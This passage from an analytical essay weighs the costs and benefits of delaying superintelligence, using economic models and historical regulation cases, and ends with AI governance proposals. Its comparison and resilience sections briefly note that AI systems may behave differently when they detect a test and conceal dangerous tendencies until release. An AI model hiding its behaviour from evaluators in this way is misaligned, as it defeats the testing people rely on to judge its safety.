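Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) considered the same trade-off in *Astronomical Waste*, from a view that counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than 10 trillion potential lives.

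He nevertheless concluded that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Extinction loses all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth at least that 10-million-year delay. Any delay that people could realistically bring about is far shorter, so for someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives, even a very small increase in safety outweighs it.

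The wait should still end at some point, because humanity could destroy itself in the meantime. Suppose this background risk is h a year and a successful launch would end it. The chance of a long future is then greatest if the launch happens when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + k). With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and the same figures as before, that threshold is about 1 per cent, and the wait is 39 years instead of 9.5. If the only other danger were natural catastrophe, which research puts below one in 870,000 a year, the wait would be about 107 years.

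Most people hold neither view in its pure form. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, yet they spend far more on their present citizens. Even a little concern for future generations considerably changes how long a delay is justified. In the earlier table, people who would give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to 7 per cent.

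### Growth against extinction

Economists usually start with income rather than lifespan. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and society chooses how long to run it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to find out which assumptions matter.

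A year of life in the United States is valued at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%. As people become richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption. Once the ratio reaches 10, society should stop using AI.

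How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. The ratio then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start in either case, because 10/2 is five, which is already below six.

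The difference arises because satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is 2. On a scale where an average American life today scores 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth.

Jones then asks how large a one-time risk society should accept to adopt the AI. In this version, AI may also halve the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with half the deaths | Infinite consumption | The same, with half the deaths |
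|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life justifies far more risk than greater wealth does. Its value isn't capped the way the value of wealth is, and extinction would itself cost people years of life. Anyone who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth should therefore accept only a small risk, and the case for accepting a large one depends on AI extending lives through better medicine.

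In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them, because all later generations would live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because society in Jones's model must either accept the AI at its present risk or give it up forever. Concern for future generations favours delay when delay makes the launch safer and the benefits will still be available afterwards.

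Jones recognises that it might be best to wait while safety improves, but his model leaves out this option. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error that had stopped the program from finding the best overall choice. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

### Could faster growth make the world safer?

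The comparison changes again if a world that stopped developing technology would be dangerous too. It would still have nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If it faced even a small constant risk of catastrophe each year, it would eventually suffer one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can therefore reduce total risk, even if it raises the risk for a while.

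Part of the argument is that a faster society spends less time at each dangerous stage. The rest concerns wealth. In their model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps rather than giving up for safety, and the other symbols are constants. A poor society keeps everything, so the risk rises with technology. A rich one gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it pays for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in economics. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

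They illustrate this with a yearly risk that is 0.1 per cent today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. In this example, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would skip a decade of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

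This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against delaying superintelligence. The result assumes that all technologies speed up together, defences as well as weapons. It also concerns dangers that last as long as society stays at a certain level of technology. If the danger comes from the step to a new technology, as when a launch might fail, taking that step earlier does not make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this kind of risk separately and find that, without a policy response, acceleration has an ambiguous effect.

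The model also relies on a planner who invests in safety whenever the benefit justifies it, but competing companies and countries have no such planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in risk.

### Learning before adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster and that, if it does, the disaster will arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and that half of those sectors could not switch back.

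Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it. The least vulnerable sectors should therefore adopt it first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

In the model, if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, the first sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it raises growth to 3.8 per cent, the first should adopt it after about 9 years but the last after almost 60, so full adoption should take longer when the technology is more productive. The model discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so benefits that grow at 3.8 per cent lose hardly any value when society postpones them. But the damage grows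 just as fast, and a sector that cannot switch back suffers it permanently.

Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. Where governments lack the information to set such taxes, they could at least keep the technology out of the most vulnerable sectors until it had a longer record of safe use.

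The model supports long waits only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. In the model, society also learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, a few early trials may be better than a general wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. A superintelligence that does not yet exist cannot cause a disaster, so years without one before its launch are weak evidence about whether the launch would be safe. The model fits the spread of existing AI through schools, hospitals and banks much better than it fits a single launch that could kill everyone.

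### How much depends on the assumptions?

Bostrom's timing formula gives very different answers when its inputs change. The table below keeps safety progress at 10 per cent a year. It includes an initial risk of 10 per cent because that was the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts that Acemoglu and Lensman cite.

| Assumption | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 10% |
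|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 19% | 9.5 years | None |
| Today's actual death rate | 6% | 21 years | 4.5 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 7% | 20 years | 4 years |
| People could live 200 more years without it | 4% | 25 years | 9 years |
| Future generations count, with 0.1% background risk | 1% | 39 years | 23 years |

The second row corrects a simplification that overstates the harm of delay. The basic example assumes a constant risk of death and 40 remaining years of life, so 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Only about 0.76 per cent actually do, because most deaths come in old age. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow older, so the best wait in the 50 per cent case is between 9.5 and 21 years.

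The benefits are also an assumption. Superintelligence might fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. If a launch that avoided catastrophe had only a 10 per cent chance of giving the average person 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, the limit in the now-or-never test would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent. The limit therefore stays high even when the benefits are quite doubtful. Outcomes worse than death, such as a permanent tyranny that people could no longer resist or escape, are a bigger problem for the test, because death is the worst outcome it includes.

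The test also faces a moral objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could be read more generally as the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. The test would then also permit killing just under 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that an atrocity. But for anyone who cares about humanity's future, it would be better than the same percentage chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

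One can reply that choosing victims is worse than exposing everyone to the same danger, and that a lottery with so many losers is unfair even if everyone had an equal chance. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they depend on rights and fairness, which the test leaves out. Once rights and fairness count, it also matters that most people never agreed to the risk. The 97 per cent figure is about average lifespan, and it cannot show that anyone may impose such a risk. Bostrom himself says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of people, and that people who reject this might accept less risk.

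Finally, people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Society could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and people would face no more risk of death in that time than they now face in ten years. He shows how such a breakthrough would change the best date to launch superintelligence but does not estimate how likely it is, although this is one of the inputs that matter most. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold already help medical researchers without superintelligence. Governments that fund this kind of research could save lives and make a delay less harmful.

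## What happened when other technologies were regulated early or late?

Nobody can yet measure what would be lost by delaying advanced AI, but there is evidence from older technologies. Governments have permitted some things that turned out to be harmful and restricted others that turned out to be safe. Both mistakes have led to deaths or poor health, and researchers have tried to estimate the harm.

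### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. Its danger to workers was obvious almost at once. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80 per cent of the workers who fell ill had convulsions, and five died, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Public Health Service held a hearing that month.

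*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts how Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Sales resumed anyway, and by 1950 his prediction had come true. Henderson could not have proved his case in 1925, because no instrument could measure small enough quantities of lead until the 1940s. Herbert Needleman did not show until 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse in class.

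The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on lead in gasoline in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes the agency's view that the law did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm". But lead began to disappear largely because it ruined catalytic converters, which new American cars needed from 1975 to reduce other pollutants. A rapid phase-down followed in 1986, 61 years after the 1925 hearing.

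*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. That is an average of 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. The researchers had blood tests from 11,616 young children, but none from before 1976, so they inferred earlier exposure from petrol sales. They then calculated the IQ loss using a link between lead and IQ found in studies from several countries. The total also includes the effect of lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period. The true figure could be well above or below 824 million, but the harm was clearly very large. Lead was added to petrol to prevent engine knocking, which ethanol also does, so drivers could have done without lead at a modestly higher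 price.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the best-known case of harmful caution. Scientists engineered it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. A prototype existed in 1999, but no country had approved the rice for farming by 2014.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life, or 2 million without discounting, because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. The figure measures years lost to illness and early death, not the number of deaths. The estimate assumes that Indian farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002 and, cautiously, that it would have prevented only about 9 per cent of the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India.

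The two economists also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. If N is the rice's net benefit, waiting is worthwhile when the feared cost is greater than

N × (μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h)

where μ is the discount rate, q is the chance that the fears are unfounded, and h is the yearly rate at which the question gets settled. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, even odds and an average wait of ten years, the threshold is 61 per cent of the net benefit, or $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this as a measure of the opponents' power. But it is the fear that would explain the delay if the government had reasoned this way, and they have no direct evidence that it did.

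Critics of the estimated loss from delaying Golden Rice object most to its 2002 start date. The first version of the rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with up to 35 in later ones, and breeders still had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In their reply, *Golden Rice* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman say that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and they blame regulation for the slow breeding. Regulators approved each genetic insertion separately, which made it very expensive to develop several at once. This may explain much of the delay, but it doesn't establish when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. If it would have been ready in 2008, the estimated loss would fall by more than half. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

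### Closing nuclear power plants

Germany had planned since around 2000 to give up nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed almost immediately, and the last three closed in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in a draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a computer model to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner based its headline, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, on this draft.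 In the version published in 2022, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the widely quoted death toll comes from an estimate they later revised.

Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) give a higher figure in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report for the Anthropocene Institute and WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power. They estimate 24,000 deaths up to March 2026, or roughly 1,600 a year. They assume that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost nuclear output until 2023, whereas the economists found that imports replaced some of it. They also say, wrongly, that the toll is six times even the most pessimistic estimate for the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. That would make the most pessimistic estimate about 4,000 deaths, but in 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 across Europe.

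The closures also had benefits, though *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) acknowledges that the value of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste is difficult to measure. These benefits would have to be very large to outweigh the harm. To save 1,100 lives a year, the closures would have to prevent a serious accident every nine years, assuming each killed 10,000 people. Germany had no such accident in half a century of nuclear power.

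Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of Fukushima. Imported fuel replaced them, electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions, and people used less heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. It concludes that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, to which it attributes 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

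Those two figures add up to 1,362, slightly more than 1,280. The conclusion therefore depends on extending the estimate beyond the 21 cities in the data, which hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the whole country had suffered at the same rate, the shutdown would have killed about 4,600 people. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution against radiation. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison with the accident.

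### Drug approval

A drug regulator can act too early or too late, and critics have accused the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of both. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

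The United States largely escaped the birth defects that thalidomide caused elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application to sell the drug in September 1960 and kept asking for better data. She was worried at first about nerve damage in adults, but her caution also protected against a danger she had not yet identified. At the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress required the agency's explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

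Critics soon argued that the new law kept good drugs from patients. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many medicines reached Britain years before they reached the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to 16 a year after it, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in countries that did not change their laws.

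Estimates of the resulting deaths depend on the date chosen for the start of the delay. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a beta blocker, for people who had survived a heart attack, and said it could save up to 10,000 lives a year. Some critics multiplied this figure by the number of years similar drugs had been used in Europe. But the main trial of timolol was published only in April 1981, and counted from then, the delay was a matter of months. American doctors could also already prescribe propranolol, a related drug.

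Later evidence is better because it covers both the benefits and harms of the same reform. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. That year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems. Hiring more reviewers could therefore reduce delay without lowering standards, but the deadlines added a safety risk.

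### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

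The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success among these cases. Countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally targeted, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040. The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure compares the treaty with a world in which nobody ever controlled CFCs, so it overstates the benefit if countries would eventually have acted separately.

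Several things made it easier to agree on the Montreal Protocol. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made around a quarter. They could develop and sell substitutes, so a ban threatened one product line rather than their whole business. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country could not refuse to join and then supply everyone else. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

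The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 limits would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer, since they only halved CFC use in rich countries. But the treaty required a scientific review at least every four years, and members could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward by four years, to 1996. Outsiders could also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

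### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, university researchers complied.

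About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety measures matched to each experiment's risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these measures into rules for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them within a few years as researchers gained experience. Genetically engineered insulin reached patients in 1982, and none of the feared epidemics occurred.

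The pause did little harm, but it is hard to say what it achieved, because the experiments might have been harmless without any precautions. Scientists observed it partly because they knew one another, depended on public grants and had few commercial rivals. It could not restrain secret research, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was building a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

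### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

| Technology | Speed of spread | Producers | Can the harm be undone? | Strategic value | Does harm give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Decades | Few | Exposure falls, but brain damage remains | Moderate | Early in workers, late in children |
| Golden Rice | Hardly grown | Mostly public breeders | Farmers can stop planting it | Low | No harm found |
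| Nuclear power | Decades | Dozens of operators | Contamination can last decades | High | Rare accidents |
| Medicines | Years | Many companies | Sales can stop, but injuries remain | Low | Usually, through trials and patients |
| CFCs | Decades | About twenty main companies | Slowly | Low | Yes, in the atmosphere |
| Recombinant DNA | Years | A few laboratories at first | Perhaps not, after an escape | High for weapons | None of the feared harm appeared |
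| Advanced AI | Months to years | Few at the frontier, many users of open models | Not once weights are public | Very high | Often for misuse, perhaps not for loss of control |

Like AI, the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol had few leading producers, and the protocol's scheduled reviews would be easy to copy. The main difference is that refrigerators could keep food cold with other coolants, whereas a government that gave up the most capable AI could fall behind its rivals in science and war. Specialised systems can replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting protein structures, but not for most. AI training also leaves no trace in the air that other countries can measure. AI is closer in strategic value to nuclear weapons, which governments control through inspections and a different kind of treaty.

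Drug approval seems to be only a partial model for testing AI before release. The FDA's experience supports hiring enough qualified examiners, but a drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial that lasts years, while developers replace a frontier model within months. Doctors could also see the damage thalidomide caused, whereas an AI system that recognises a test might conceal a dangerous tendency until after its release.

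Golden Rice and the nuclear closures show that restricting a technology can leave other harms in place. Germans kept using electricity after the reactors closed, and much of it came from coal. If one country halted its safest AI developers, companies there might likewise turn to foreign or open models with weaker safeguards. This objection is weaker against a rule that covers all suppliers, or one that delays a new system while leaving existing ones available. Golden Rice also shows the harm in distrusting a useful product because of how it was made. A rule for superintelligence that also covered medical AI could repeat that mistake.

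Leaded petrol is the strongest case against waiting for proof, but even there the harm built up gradually, and children's exposure fell quickly once the lead was removed. Some harms from AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks, will probably also grow in public view and give governments time to respond, but loss of control might not. The scientists at Asilomar faced a problem more like loss of control, since a single escape could have been irreversible. They could solve it with laboratory safeguards because the organisms could not look for a way out.

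### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened or someone campaigned about them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection, and most of its cases are warnings that governments ignored. The agency recognised the imbalance and commissioned a search for cases in which governments had regulated something that proved harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real ones.

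The true share of false warnings may be higher than one in 22. Once a government bans a product, few people go on studying it, so nobody may ever learn that it was safe. The search also excluded cases in which avoiding a real danger created a worse one, as critics say happened with nuclear power. Wrongly withholding a drug is also harder to notice than wrongly approving one, because patients who die without the drug rarely know that it could have saved them, while victims of a bad drug can name it in court.

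The sample is also biased the other way. People seldom write books about technologies that were regulated sensibly and without much controversy, or about those that were never regulated and did no harm. No history could include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that humanity will survive the next powerful technology.

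## Should binding rules come before the evidence of harm?

Governments acted decades late on leaded petrol and held back Golden Rice without evidence that it did harm. With advanced AI, they must decide before they know which mistake they are closer to making. Adam Thierer, an American libertarian writer, would rely on markets and existing law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), would make society more resilient to harm rather than restrict AI development. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, thinks the dangers already justify limits on what companies may release. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate now and use it only when needed.

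### Leaving it to markets and existing law

Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies may build and sell what they like unless it breaks an existing law, such as the law against fraud, and the government helps the industry agree on voluntary standards. This spares officials from guessing about future harms. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, also worried about overregulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, although he wanted simpler rules rather than none.

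Existing law prevents some harm, because a company that expects its victims to sue has a reason to be careful. But victims have to prove what caused their losses, and a company can lose no more than it is worth, so lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against damage that would exceed that amount.

Winter and Bullock object that support for this position usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. People who think governments overregulated nuclear power stations still don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is likely to do it badly. Controlling only military uses, as a defender of markets might propose, is hard when the same model can write software for a shop and attack a power grid.

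### Making society harder to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't think governments should base policy on estimates of catastrophic risk. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

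Some call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements ruled that out. However, astronomers could study the asteroid from a safe distance, years ahead, whereas researchers may have to build a dangerous AI system to find out whether it is dangerous.

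Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They propose what they call "no regret" policies: protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems and helping defenders to adopt AI. They also favour open models and competition between regulators, but they acknowledge that both could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course on open models would be difficult, since nobody can recall published weights.

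Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Thompson defends such restrictions, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Restrictions could therefore delay access only briefly, and a cheaper way to train models could defeat them all at once. Someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI helped the buyer. Automated tools have long found computer security flaws on a scale no human could match, and although the tools were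 free to everyone, defenders made better use of them than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the next transition could be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is strong for misuse, where an attacker can be stopped at many points, but weaker for loss of control. They argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. But some models already behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in minor tasks may not predict behaviour in major ones. Resilience also requires many agencies and businesses to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at organising this.

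### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Its weak form is only the claim that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments endorsed a version of this for serious or irreversible environmental damage and called for cost-effective measures. Few people reject the weak form, but it doesn't specify how much a government should restrict.

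The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might endanger health or safety until its proponents prove that it is safe. It would stop frontier model development for the foreseeable future, because nobody can prove that these models are safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it rules out every course a government could take, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. Closing nuclear plants or delaying drugs, for example, can cause deaths. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the new or frightening ones.

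One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, such as human extinction. Sunstein himself supports a limited principle against catastrophe. This restores some guidance, because most losses from caution are smaller or temporary, such as a two-year delay to a useful product.

Winter and Bullock accept this argument in theory but doubt that it settles much about AI. They argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so forgoing it could also lead to catastrophe, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries if democracies stopped. The first point is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, because AI could still help prevent later disasters, except those that happened during the delay. The second depends on whether other countries would also stop.

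They also describe a milder version that the European Union endorses, in which officials weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. This form of precaution is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with extra attention to unconfirmed harms.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs more justification if it responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses normal lawmaking to impose it. Limiting a model's release because criminals might misuse it burdens a company for what other people would do. With loss of control, however, the developer would be directly responsible, so this second objection largely disappears. A legislature could avoid the third by passing an ordinary law.

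### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock define "transformative AI" as AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They assume that there is a real possibility such AI will arrive within ten years, and that its abilities, its risks and the best response to it are all profoundly uncertain. They also assume that governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance, and that institutions capable of doing so take years to build.

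In a preview draft, Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of this AI would probably outweigh its risks. The argument is stronger without this assumption, because people who expect a disaster have at least as much reason to want a competent government.

The measures they propose mostly supply the government with information:

- **Reporting.** Companies would send sensitive test results to a government office and publish less sensitive information. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies followed their own safety policies.
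- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees could report a serious danger to the government even if their company had broken no law. This matters because releasing a dangerous model is often legal.
- **Information sharing.** Agencies and allied governments would set up secure channels before an emergency, and competition authorities would make clear which safety information rival companies may exchange.
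- **Updatable definitions.** A regulator, rather than the legislature, would define which models the rules cover. A Californian bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.
- **Testing.** Governments would evaluate frontier models themselves and help to pay for independent testers.
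- **Security.** Governments would set standards to protect model weights from theft, and could require companies to meet them in order to win public contracts.

Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important task. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding the United States gives its equivalent, and they think even the British sum is far too little. They call their approach radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. This goes too far, since the same money could pay for a measure more likely to work.

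The plan suits AI companies. Bullock discussed "industry convenience concerns" on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. When the Biden administration consulted companies about its reporting rule, none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. Their agreement may mean that the rule was sensible, but it also shows how little the rule would have constrained them.

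A more serious problem is that the government might never act. Winter and Bullock would regulate once it "becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they set no test for when that point has been reached. Companies will have more money and more users by then, and they can always say the evidence is still unclear. Bullock concedes in a shorter version of the argument (2026) that people who favour strict regulation will find the approach too weak, but he replies that it would still improve on what exists now.

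The two scholars also left out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could abuse them against its opponents. They have good reason to worry about that, but without those powers, a government with excellent information might still need a new law before it could stop a dangerous project, and by their count the US Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

### When is it worth waiting?

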